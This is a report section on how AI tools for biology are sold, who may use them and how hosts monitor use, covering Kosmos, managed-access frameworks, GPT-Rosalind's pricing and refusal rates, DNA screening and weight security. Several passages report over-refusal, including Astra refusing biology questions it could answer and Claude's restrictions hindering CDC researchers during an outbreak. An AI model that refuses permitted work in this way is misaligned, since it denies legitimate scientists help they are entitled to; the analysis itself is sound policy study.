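An AI scientist has many more parts than a protein design model, which is mostly a file of weights and a program to run it. Kosmos needs language models, software to coordinate dozens of agents, an index of about 150 million papers, and isolated computers on which the agents can run code safely. Edison says it does not distribute the papers, so it could hardly give customers the index. White and colleagues describe considerable work to keep the agents from leaking passwords or installing malicious software, and a customer who received only the weights would have to repeat it.

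A service also lets the seller improve the product without asking customers to install anything. Edison replaced its literature agent in February 2026, about three months after releasing it, and its chemistry agent in April. This can be a nuisance for scientists, because a paper may depend on a version that no longer exists. Anyone who publishes results from Kosmos can save the notebooks when the run ends, so that other researchers can rerun the analysis even if Edison has retired the system that wrote it.

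Edison designed its new platform so that a drug company can install it on its own premises, without using any external services. The customer runs the system itself, under contract, and its unpublished results stay inside the company. This costs Edison more to support than a website, which helps explain why it now concentrates on large customers. Under an agreement with Pfizer, Edison's scientists and engineers will work with Pfizer's research teams to build Kosmos into the teams' work, according to Edison Scientific.

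These contracts also give Edison access to data it could not download. Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery* reports that Incyte's head of research, Pablo Cagnoni, saw an opportunity for his company's data to help train Kosmos. Edison presents such training as a private advantage for each partner. That is true only if no one but Incyte benefits from the model trained on its data, so the contract should specify who may use the model and what happens to it when the agreement ends. Edison trains on ordinary users' uploaded data files only with their permission, but it may train on their inputs and outputs unless they opt out in the account settings. An input can contain an unpublished hypothesis, so a cautious laboratory should opt out before using the service.

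### Depending on another company's model

A company can sell an AI scientist without training its own leading language model, which few companies can afford to do. FutureHouse, the non-profit that Edison grew out of, built an earlier version of its literature agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When language models improve, products like this improve with little effort from their makers. White and colleagues write that their agents once needed specially built tools, but that by 2026 models wrote code well enough for Edison to do without most of them.

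If a general model can write its own analysis tools, a rival also needs fewer of the specialised tools that Edison spent years building, as does a drug company with a few good engineers. The model's supplier has the strongest position. Anthropic can add a research application to a subscription that customers already pay for, while an independent seller has to cover the cost of every run. A $200 report is harder to sell to a scientist whose subscription can already do part of the job.

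A supplier can also change its prices, retire a model or restrict its use in biology, as OpenAI does by reserving GPT-Rosalind, its life science model, for vetted organisations. Even a routine update can alter the seller's product. If a new model is better at code but more likely to overstate its conclusions, the old model's accuracy figures no longer apply, and the seller has to repeat the tests before making any promises about accuracy.

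Edison seems to be trying to reduce this dependence. Rodriques says Edison can now train the models underlying Kosmos on a partner's own experimental and reasoning data. To do this, and to run installations cut off from outside services, Edison presumably needs the weights of at least some models, such as open-weight ones it has adapted. These may be less capable than the best hosted models, so a drug company may have to choose between the strongest system and the most private one. To decide, it can run both on the same finished project and compare how many claims its scientists have to correct.

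## Deciding who may use the tool

Google reviews each application for AlphaFold 3's weights, and OpenAI offers its life science model, GPT-Rosalind, only to organisations it has approved. Both are forms of managed access, in which users must meet stated conditions to get a tool. A check that keeps out dangerous applicants will also keep out some honest ones, so a developer has to decide which tools are risky enough to need a check and how much evidence to ask applicants for.

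### Four levels of risk

In their January 2026 framework, Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools into four levels by how much each could help someone cause harm. They rank a tool higher if its developer trained or tested it on new laboratory data, if it can design working molecules very unlike those in nature, or if its predictions hold across many kinds of organism. The table gives their example for each level and the users they would allow.

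| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that scores whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of protein or DNA sequence, with no laboratory tests of its outputs | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
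| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

An identifiable, legitimate user has a working email address or phone number and some link to an institution or group with a proper interest in such tools. A university email address may be enough to show the link. To establish a reason for access, the developer also speaks to the applicant by phone or video, or checks government identification, and looks for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. To confirm a specific project, it checks grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

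Suppose a postdoctoral researcher wants to use the level 3 model that redesigns gene therapy viruses. If the developer hosts it, she can register with her university address and might start the same day. If she needs the weights, perhaps to train the model further on her own measurements, she must also prove her identity and show that she works in the field. She would face the same extra checks to use a level 4 model through an API.

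Carter and Butchello allow lighter checks for an API because a host can spot misuse and step in, which it can't do once someone has the weights. The lighter checks therefore make sense only if the host monitors use, and they admit that many of the methods for doing this are underdeveloped. A small host that never looks at its users' requests should check users as strictly as if it were giving them the weights.

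The licence also gets stricter as the level rises. Users of a level 1 tool may share it freely, and users of a level 2 tool may pass it on only to other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4 they may not share it at all, and the developer might ask them to sign the licence instead of accepting it with a click on a web page.

Many of these checks come from companies that make DNA to order. When an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, those companies often ask for proof that the institution is genuine and for a biosafety officer's signature. That is more than Carter and Butchello ask for even at level 4. The difference is reasonable because a DNA company ships physical material, while a design tool produces only information.

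### Placing a tool on the scale

A full risk assessment needs people who understand how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, and many developers don't know anyone who does. As a shortcut, Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, adapted from an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The maker of a protein design model, for example, would consider whether someone could use it to make a known toxin more harmful.

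The rule about laboratory testing gives developers a reason to skip the tests. A tool that demonstrably works is more useful to an attacker, so it makes sense to rate it higher. But a developer that tests its designs and publishes the results may have to restrict its tool, while a competitor with an equally capable but untested model can stay at level 2. A funder could remove this incentive by requiring the tests.

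Carter and Butchello developed the framework by interviewing developers and funders behind six examples of managed access, interviewing 15 more experts about an early draft, and holding an online workshop in September 2025. This is good evidence of what scientists will tolerate and what small groups can afford, but it doesn't show whether the checks would stop anyone, because the project did not try them on real applicants. Carter and Butchello present their guidance as a starting point for developers to adapt.

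Low-risk tools should have no checks because a check would likely exclude far more honest applicants than malicious ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tool and five of them intend harm. A check that stops four of the five but also turns away 3% of the honest applicants would exclude about 300 scientists. That is not justified for a model that scores whether two proteins stick together, but it probably is for one that predicts which changes would make a dangerous virus worse.

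Even a strict check won't stop a malicious user with the right job. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would probably have passed every check in the table.

Checks also take staff time. If each application takes half an hour and 2,000 people apply in a year, reviewing them takes 1,000 hours, or about half a working year for one person. OpenAI can easily pay for that, but a university group that gives its tool away may not be able to, and the person who knows the procedure may leave when a grant ends. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that host many groups' tools and check their users.

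### Letting institutions vouch for their scientists

Banks have to verify their customers' identities and watch their accounts for signs of money laundering. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose similar know-your-customer checks for biological AI tools. They argue mainly that software can't reliably tell whether a new protein is dangerous. A filter that compares designs with known pathogens will miss a harmful design that resembles nothing known, so they think it is better to check whether the user is trustworthy.

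Under one proposal, a scientist applies through her institution, which confirms her identity and vouches for the project. The company hosting the tool keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this. It might accept many institutions for a small protein language model, but only those with proven oversight for a model that designs whole genomes. The company also refuses anyone on US government sanctions or terrorism lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

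This is the first of three tiers. The second screens the designs that users generate, and the third looks for suspicious patterns over time. Both use what the scientist declared when she applied. If her project is an influenza vaccine, a reviewer would expect designs that resemble viral proteins and let her continue. The same designs from someone who said he was studying mitochondrial genomes, the small set of genes in a cell's energy-producing parts, would lead to a closer review.

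Carter and Butchello would have the developer or platform check users, while Feldman and colleagues would leave most of the checking to the employer. An employer already knows its staff, so checking them takes less work and is probably more accurate. This works less well for a company of three people, where the founder would be vouching for herself. Feldman and colleagues count corporate research departments as institutions, but one of their suggested signs of trustworthiness is a biosafety committee, which a start-up that only writes software has no reason to have.

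Independent researchers could ask an institution to sponsor them. The institution would be responsible for supervising them and would lose standing with the host if they misused the tool. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That seems unfair. A university might refuse because its lawyers worry about liability or because nobody there knows the applicant.

They also want hosts to share lists of people and institutions that have lost access, so that a banned user can't move to another platform. They do require a human to review each case before a host suspends anyone. But a scientist banned by mistake would still lose access to other tools too, so a host that joins such a scheme should also offer an appeal, preferably to someone who didn't make the original decision.

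Like the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework, this proposal has not been tested. Feldman and colleagues expect it to add little burden, because scientists already get approval for laboratory work and grants. This is probably true at large universities, which have offices to handle such requests.

### GPT-Rosalind, from preview to paid product

GPT-Rosalind shows how a large company vets customers in practice. It is a language model for research in biology and drug discovery, and OpenAI launched it on 16 April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives three principles for deciding who is eligible:

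- Beneficial use: the organisation does legitimate scientific research with clear public benefit.
- Governance and safety oversight: it has controls to prevent misuse.
- Controlled access: it limits the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed environment.

OpenAI approves the organisation, which then decides which of its staff may use the model. This resembles the vouching system in *Know Your Scientist*, except that OpenAI also judges the research. The principles are sensible but vague. OpenAI did not define "clear public benefit" in the announcement or say how much governance it required, so a small company couldn't tell in advance whether it would qualify. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, which all have large compliance departments.

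On 29 May OpenAI added a programme for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should give defenders an advantage over attackers. The programme's users are the people most likely to need answers about dangerous pathogens, so a model that refuses such questions hinders them most.

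Organisations outside the United States could apply from June, about seven weeks after the launch, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). OpenAI also offered a workspace that it manages to approved organisations without an Enterprise account, as described in its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. This helps smaller companies, which may lack their own secure environment or not want a large contract.

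On 11 September OpenAI ended the preview and confirmed that the model was available worldwide to eligible organisations. Use during the preview did not count against customers' credits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Published prices took effect on 5 October, after early customers had had almost six months to build the model into their work.

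### What GPT-Rosalind-6 customers pay for

GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version that OpenAI released in June, was a separate model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes it as GPT-5.5, the company's general model at the time, with further training. In OpenAI's own tests, the extra training raised scores a little, from 25.1% to 27.5% in medicinal chemistry and from 55.8% to 63.2% on questions about laboratory protocols.

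OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), citing the system card OpenAI published that day, reports that the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's general model, with no added training. It differs from Astra in that it refuses fewer requests and only approved customers may use it.

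OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific to develop a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. The two models have the same weights, so most of the gap in correct answers probably comes from questions that Astra could have answered but refused.

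GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses about five times as often as GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which refused 1.8% of the questions. Customers who upgraded may find that some requests no longer work. OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons, and it rates the model's biological and chemical capability as High, one level below the top of the company's scale.

The same model weights can be used with different limits for different users. OpenAI says it trained Astra to allow stricter limits for users flagged as potentially high risk. GPT-Rosalind-6 may use another method to loosen limits.

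GPT-Rosalind-6 reportedly costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, though buyers should confirm this on OpenAI's price page. Astra costs $10 and $50, according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. At these prices, a job to review papers and plan experiments that uses 2 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens would cost $60 with GPT-Rosalind-6 and $40 with Astra.

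| | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 2 × $15 = $30 | 0.4 × $75 = $30 | $60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 × $10 = $20 | 0.4 × $50 = $20 | $40 |

OpenAI apparently charges a different rate for Astra prompts longer than 272,000 tokens, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a fact sheet on a personal website. The $40 cost therefore assumes that the customer splits the input into at least eight requests. The fact sheet also lists a 50% discount on Astra for work sent in batches, which would cut the cost to $20. A buyer should ask whether GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same discount.

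If the weights are the same, the extra $20 buys no added scientific ability and is worth paying only if Astra's refusals get in the way. If a scientist's time costs $100 an hour and working around a refusal takes half an hour, each refusal costs $50. GPT-Rosalind-6 pays for itself if it avoids at least two refusals in every five jobs. A virology group might easily run into that many, while a company working on arthritis drugs might never see one.

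OpenAI's results make the upgrade look more valuable than this because they compare GPT-Rosalind-6 with version 5.5. The medicinal chemistry score, for example, rose from 28.9% to 49.6%. An approved customer should compare the new model with Astra by running 50 questions from its own work on both and counting the refusals, and should repeat the test from time to time. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, less than three weeks after GPT-Rosalind-6, so Astra may soon be the wrong comparison.

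### When a model refuses legitimate work

The 29.2% comes from a test of questions about biological risk, some of which may deserve a refusal, so it is not the share of ordinary biology questions that Astra refuses. To learn how often its tool obstructs legitimate work, a developer needs a separate set of questions from working scientists, and experts to decide which ones the tool should have answered.

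Refusals can do harm when the work is urgent. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that restrictions on Anthropic's Claude hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. These researchers would pass almost any legitimacy check, so a way to verify who they were could have allowed Claude to help them without giving everyone the same access.

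A public health agency should get approval for trusted access before an outbreak, because it will lose days to paperwork if it first applies during one. The developer should also keep a contact who can deal with urgent problems. GPT-Rosalind-6 has a separate route for government bodies, limited to approved uses in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

Approved users still face conditions. According to Infobae, customers must have a qualified person review GPT-Rosalind-6's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision. The model is not in ChatGPT's ordinary chat tab, and customers need separate approval to use it through the API. A laboratory that wants to connect the model to its own software should ask for that approval at the start.

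### Who gets left out

Criteria for who counts as a legitimate user tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. For this reason, several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees asked for flexible criteria, especially for scientists in poorer countries. One wanted a person rather than an automatic check to judge the evidence. For example, a researcher at a new institute in Malawi may have no institutional email address and few publications, but she could explain her work in a ten-minute call.

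Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, says in Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* that it is harder to define a legitimate researcher outside US institutions. A US company knows which American universities are genuine and can easily check a federal grant, but it may know nothing about a private college in Indonesia, and refusing an applicant is quicker than checking. The lists that Feldman and colleagues want hosts to use are also American, so US foreign policy would help decide who may use a tool.

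Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that researchers may fear their interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign scientists may also be reluctant to register with a platform run by the US government. A developer can reduce these worries by collecting only the information it needs and promising not to publish names or research plans.

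Price also excludes people. On 15 October OpenAI introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* describes it as sponsored access for eligible laboratories, and Infobae reports that it covers only universities in the United States. A laboratory in Nairobi that got ordinary approval and ran the $60 job twice a week would pay about $6,200 a year, while a similar laboratory in Boston could apply for sponsorship.

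OpenAI offers a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 biological databases and tools, and anyone can use it without vetting. Anthropic offers free seats to scientists and Latent Labs offers a free daily quota, but both companies check applicants first. Scientists who don't need the riskiest functions can also download an open model, such as Biohub's, without approval.

Funders could do more to help small and foreign laboratories get access. An organisation that has funded a project has already checked the people and the plans, so a platform can accept its grant as proof of that check. According to Carter and Butchello, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to an equitable platform for its own biological AI tools. Its grantees would not have to prove their legitimacy to a company that doesn't know them.

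### The seller's power to choose

The company that decides which applicants are legitimate usually also sells the tool, and sometimes competes with them. Anthropic has drug programmes of its own, and OpenAI's chief executive has discussed taking royalties on customers' drugs. Such a company could approve its partners quickly and leave their rivals waiting. An applicant refused without explanation can't tell whether the reason was safety or commercial interest.

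The seller also has a more ordinary reason to be too strict. Admitting the wrong person risks a scandal and perhaps new regulation, while refusing an honest biotechnology company with ten employees loses the seller one small customer and is unlikely to make the news. Excessive caution mostly harms people outside the company, so the company has little reason to take that harm into account.

The case for letting developers decide is that they know their own models best and can act immediately, while legislation takes years. A cautious start is easier to defend when the developer later relaxes the conditions. OpenAI has widened access to GPT-Rosalind from US companies in April to organisations worldwide in June and academic laboratories in October, although GPT-Rosalind-6 kept the same eligibility rules as version 5.5.

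Developers can make their decisions fairer at little cost. Carter and Butchello ask for transparent, defensible and consistent criteria. A company could publish examples of organisations that would and would not qualify, set a deadline for its answers, explain each refusal and let someone outside the sales team hear appeals. It could also report how many applicants it accepts from each country. Funders and journals are well placed to ask for these numbers before they support work that depends on a restricted tool.

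Vetting users of one product also does less good as general models improve. In November OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding, across five targets, for proteins based on designs from GPT-6.2, a general model. Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose candidates for testing. Carter and Butchello's framework covers tools trained on biological data for use in biology, so it leaves out a general model that can do the same work. Checking every user of a protein design tool achieves little if anybody can get similar designs from a chatbot that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The general model's refusals would then matter more for safety than the specialised tool's vetting.

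## Monitoring use and protecting the model

A developer that has approved a user doesn't know what she will do with the tool. The developer can find out only if the tool runs on its own computers or a host's. Carter and Butchello see managed access as the groundwork for this oversight.

### What a host can do after release

When a scientist asks a hosted tool to design binders for a protein, the host can check the protein before running the model and check the designs before releasing them. It can store the request under her account so that a reviewer can later see what else she has asked for. It can also cap her daily number of designs and suspend her account while it asks about the project.

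Chan and colleagues point out that logs are only as useful as the procedures for examining them, and want monitoring to feed directly into incident response. Even a small host therefore needs someone who reads the alerts and a rule for when that person may suspend an account.

A host can also correct a safeguard after release. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which existing methods of screening DNA orders did not reliably detect AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised methods did much better. A host that screens its users' designs can install such an improvement once for all its customers. The developer of an open model can also publish an improved version, but users can keep using the old one.

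Rivera (2025) weighs these advantages against what honest users lose in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*. Researchers often improve a tool by fine-tuning it on their own data or building it into other software, and an API can prevent both. A host can make up for some of this by doing the fine-tuning itself, as Cradle does when it trains separate models for each customer on that customer's measurements. Rivera's other objection, that most academic groups could not afford the servers, is harder to answer.

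### Why a design model can't refuse

Developers can train a chatbot to recognise and decline dangerous requests because the requests are in words. A protein or DNA model usually receives a sequence or a structure and returns another. Chan and colleagues explain that such a model has no representation of what the user intends, so refusal training cannot work on it. *ProtGPT2 is Not Biosecure by Default* reports a test of one protein language model with more than 200 types of input. The model accepted all of them, including toxins and text that was not a protein.

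Developers can leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, as EvolutionaryScale did for the open version of ESM3. Chan and colleagues conclude from later studies of ESM3 and the DNA model Evo 2 that this is not enough, because a model can keep or regain some of the ability its developers tried to exclude. Most of the protection therefore has to come from controlling access to the model and checking its inputs and outputs.

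Language models can refuse requests, but in SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark cited by Chan and colleagues, a model's refusals poorly predicted how risky its protein sequences were. Refusals also get in the way of experts. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and made trusted access the primary safeguard instead.

OpenAI now divides its approved customers into two tiers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes the newest model. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and uses version 5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Organisations need a further review to move up to Research, so OpenAI seems to monitor customers more closely when it has vetted them less.

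An AI agent needs limits on what it does as well as on what it writes. Chan and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, running it in an isolated environment, recording every tool it uses, and having a person approve any step that affects safety. An agent connected to laboratory robots would therefore need approval before starting a risky experiment.

### Checking requests and designs

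The Nuclear Threat Initiative has built an early version of a check for tools that design binders, which Yassif, Teran and Palmer describe in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*. A protein language model represents the protein the user wants to bind as a list of numbers that reflects its functional properties. The software uses these numbers to flag targets that resemble those in a database of potentially harmful ones.

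A design's target is usually a known protein that the software can compare with others on record, even if the design itself looks like nothing in nature. Checking targets also requires far fewer decisions, since a campaign of 50,000 designs against one protein needs only one check. If the software checked every design instead and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, an innocent customer's campaign would produce 50 false alarms, which would take a reviewer 12.5 hours to clear at 15 minutes each.

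The method works only for tools that ask the user to name a target, and Yassif and colleagues say that both the software and the database need more work. Many proteins that matter to human health are also drug targets, so a match alone does not justify refusing a request, and a reviewer also needs to know who is asking. Yassif and colleagues therefore expect the check to work better alongside programmes that vet users.

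Checks on finished designs usually compare them with known hazards, so Feldman and colleagues don't rely on these checks alone. Rivera wants US funding agencies to pay for software that predicts what a protein does from its sequence. He expects developing it to take a lot of research.

### The check at the DNA company

A harmful protein design can't hurt anyone until someone makes the protein, which usually starts with an order for DNA. The company that receives the order can therefore check designs from any tool, including open models that have no host. In synthesis screening, software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, and the company verifies the customer. If the sequence matches, staff can ask what it is for before shipping it.

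At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that this is where the hazard arises, because a design is only a prediction that may not work. Rivera agrees that designs currently need extensive laboratory testing, but expects better tools to reduce it. He adds that DNA screening is one of the last chances to stop a threat, and that it makes mistakes. In one study, several popular screening programs missed more than 10% of AI-redesigned sequences of concern, though their developers have since updated them.

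Records from a design tool could help a DNA synthesis company judge an order. Carter and Wheeler, in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, suggest recording information while a user designs a molecule and adding a cryptographic signature, which would show whether anyone had later altered the record. If the record included the project's target and purpose, a company that received an order for an unusual sequence would have some evidence of why the customer wanted it. Until most tools produce such records, though, the lack of one would not show that an order was suspicious.

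Some customers would not want a DNA company to read such a record. Chan and colleagues describe a more discreet screening system, SecureDNA, which compares a customer's order with a database of hazards without revealing the contents of either. This protects the customer's secrets and keeps the list of hazards from circulating.

### Customers who don't want to be watched

A drug company's sequences are trade secrets, and the company could lose the drug if they leak before it files for a patent. Sellers of design tools therefore compete by promising to limit what they do with customers' data. These promises can conflict with monitoring for misuse, which works best when the host keeps all the data and has staff who can read it.

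According to Cradle's *Security and Privacy*, the company uses a customer's data only to train that customer's own models, and never combines data or models from different customers. Attackers may be able to extract training data from a model, as Chan and colleagues warn, so a shared model could expose one company's designs to another. With the customer's permission, Cradle may also use the data to test new methods. It deletes everything within seven days of the end of the contract.

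By default, only Cradle's DevOps staff, who keep the software running, can access customer data. Other employees can get temporary access for jobs such as debugging, and Cradle logs that access. Cradle's *Better proteins, in every round you run* says that data is "accessible only to those the customer authorizes". Both can be true only if signing the contract counts as authorising Cradle's staff, so a customer should ask who has access and when Cradle would tell it that someone new has been given access.

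Benchling's *Data Protection & Security* says that the suppliers of the language models Benchling uses keep data temporarily or only in memory, and may not train models on it. Benchling trains its own models on customers' data only with their permission.

Edison goes further. When it installs Kosmos on a drug company's premises, little or no data leaves the building, according to White and colleagues.

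| Product | Where the customer's data goes | Who may train models on it | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle | Google Cloud data centres in the EU | Cradle, for that customer's models only | Cradle deletes it within 7 days of the contract's end |
| Benchling's AI features | Benchling, and outside suppliers of language models | Benchling with permission; outside suppliers never | Outside suppliers keep it temporarily or only in memory |
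| Kosmos on the customer's premises | The customer's own computers | Edison, if the partnership agreement provides for it | It stays with the customer |

Cradle has the most opportunity to look for misuse, because it keeps customers' sequences for as long as their contracts last. Its security page describes monitoring for intruders but doesn't mention screening for dangerous designs, though Cradle may do this without publishing it. An investigator would find none of a customer's sequences at Cradle a month after that customer had left.

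The suppliers behind Benchling can automatically check a request as it passes through their computers. If they then delete it, they can't compare it with the same person's later requests. They therefore can't search for suspicious patterns over time, which Feldman and colleagues propose as their third line of defence.

With Kosmos, most of the oversight falls to the customer. White and colleagues say the platform monitors and limits traffic between the agents' isolated computers and other services. This mainly protects against faulty or hijacked agents, and Edison would presumably not see the records from a private installation unless the customer shared them.

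A large drug company can probably be trusted with this responsibility, since it has biosafety staff and a great deal to lose. It still has to consider its own employees, whom Chan and colleagues describe as a distinct risk because they can get around the usual checks. A seller could include screening software in the private installation that alerts the customer's biosafety officer. The contract could also require the customer to keep its logs for a few years and produce them if there is an investigation, and the seller would see no sequences in the meantime.

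A start-up with nobody to vouch for its founder also has nobody independent to read the monitoring alerts, so a seller of a high-risk tool would do better to refuse such a start-up a private installation.

### Keeping the weights from being stolen

A host's controls on a model are only fully effective while no one else has a copy of the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading general AI model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The early leak of Stable Diffusion shows that this can happen to a smaller company too.

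RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and break-ins. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should keep out. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker explained that level 1 protects against amateurs and level 3 against criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 5 is for a developer that is a priority target of a state. The speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3, with perhaps a few measures from level 4. The companies do not publish their security levels.

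RAND's analysis concerns models whose weights fill terabytes, and it assumes that this size makes theft easier to notice or prevent. Many biological models are far smaller. The AlphaFold 3 weights are about 1 GB and could be copied in about 80 seconds over a connection of 100 megabits per second, while a terabyte would take about 22 hours. Even the largest ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, would fill only about 200 GB at two bytes per parameter.

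A company with a small model therefore can't rely on spotting an unusually large transfer, and has to limit who can access the file. RAND recommends interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy its weights. Keeping fewer copies also helps. Every partner or approved academic who receives the weights has to protect them too, and the developer has little control over how well they do so.

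Thieves may also be able to reproduce a model without stealing its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the theft of know-how, which is harder to isolate than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories. Some of it can be explained in a short conversation. This kind of theft matters most for models that are cheap to train, because someone who has learned the method could build another.

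Cradle and Benchling publish security certifications instead of RAND levels. Both report SOC 2 Type II, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These certifications are useful to customers whose sequences are on the seller's computers, but they don't show what kind of attacker the company could keep out.

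Cradle's information security officer, Noé Lutz, also works on machine learning, which is normal at a company of that size. Lutz, who used to lead threat analysis teams at Google, argues that young companies can now get protections that only the largest technology companies once had, without hundreds of security engineers. That is probably true of protection against ordinary criminals. But RAND notes that US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches, so a start-up can hardly promise to keep out a determined state.

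An academic group with a high-risk model would find it harder still. Rivera suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already protect classified research, could host such models and give vetted scientists access. This would also spare the group the cost of servers.

### Evidence that monitoring stops misuse

There seems to be no published case in which monitoring a biological design tool stopped someone from causing harm. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Rivera cites one. This is weak evidence against monitoring, because there may have been few attempts to stop, and a company that stopped one might have good reasons to tell only the police.

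The existing evidence is about software. Screening programs can detect more of the dangerous sequences after an update, and Yassif and colleagues have shown that a check on binding targets can work in one narrow setting. Neither result shows how a person with bad intentions would respond to these safeguards, since that person might give up or might look for an open model instead.

Rivera concludes that nobody has clearly shown managed access to be proportionate for current biological design tools, and that in most cases it would probably hinder legitimate science more than the added security justifies. He wants government agencies to define which capabilities are dangerous before developers build expensive controls. Chan and colleagues regard access control as the most important safeguard because nobody can enforce the others without it. Rivera also expects riskier tools soon and supports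 managed access for those, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

Hosts could provide better evidence, without naming customers, by publishing how many requests they flag each year, how many turn out to be innocent, how long the reviews take and how many accounts they close. If a host flagged 2,000 requests and closed no accounts, its customers and funders could reasonably ask whether the screening was worth the delays.

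## Letting outsiders test a closed tool

Customers of a closed tool rely on the seller to tell them how well it works and how it screens for misuse. When a company publishes results without code, weights or a method, readers can still check a few things. If the company used a public benchmark, they can run open competitors on it and compare the scores with those the company reported for them. If it published the sequences of its designs, any laboratory can make the proteins and measure them. These checks can expose an unfair comparison or a design that doesn't work, but they can't show how often the tool succeeds.

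One reason is test data leakage, which happens when a model's training data include the test cases or close relatives of them. Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar cases right and 30% of new ones. If 40 of a benchmark's 100 cases have relatives in the training data, the model will score 54%, nearly twice the 30% a customer with a new target should expect.

Readers also can't see the failures a company leaves out. If a company runs ten projects and each has a one in five chance of an impressive result by luck, it has an 89% chance of getting at least one to publish. A hosted tool can also change after a study of it is published. GPT-Rosalind-6, for example, refuses far more of OpenAI's biological risk questions than version 5.5 did, so a study of one version may not apply to the other.

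### Isomorphic's drug design engine

Isomorphic Labs described IsoDDE, its drug design engine, in a 27-page technical report in February 2026. The table gives the main results, most as listed in Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. The first two rows show success rates, and the others show scores on which 1 is perfect.

| Task | Test | IsoDDE | Comparison |
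|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a small molecule on a protein | Hardest category of the Runs N' Poses benchmark | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Predicting how an antibody grips its target, to high accuracy | 334 new pairs | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Predicting binding strength | FEP+ 4 | 0.85 | Physics simulation: 0.78 |
| Predicting binding strength | OpenFE | 0.73 | Physics simulation: 0.72 |
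| Predicting binding strength | CASP16 | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Finding pockets where a drug could bind | Recent structures held back from training | 0.75 | P2Rank, an open tool: 0.51 |

The results for placing molecules and antibodies are the most impressive. IsoDDE's lead of 0.01 on OpenFE is too small to matter, although it achieved this without the measured structures that the physics simulations need.

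The antibody result also depends on how many attempts each model makes. When Isomorphic ran IsoDDE with 1,000 attempts per pair, its success rate rose from 39% to 59%. Academics with the AlphaFold 3 weights, and anyone with Boltz-2, could check whether those models also improve with more attempts if they can obtain the same 334 pairs.

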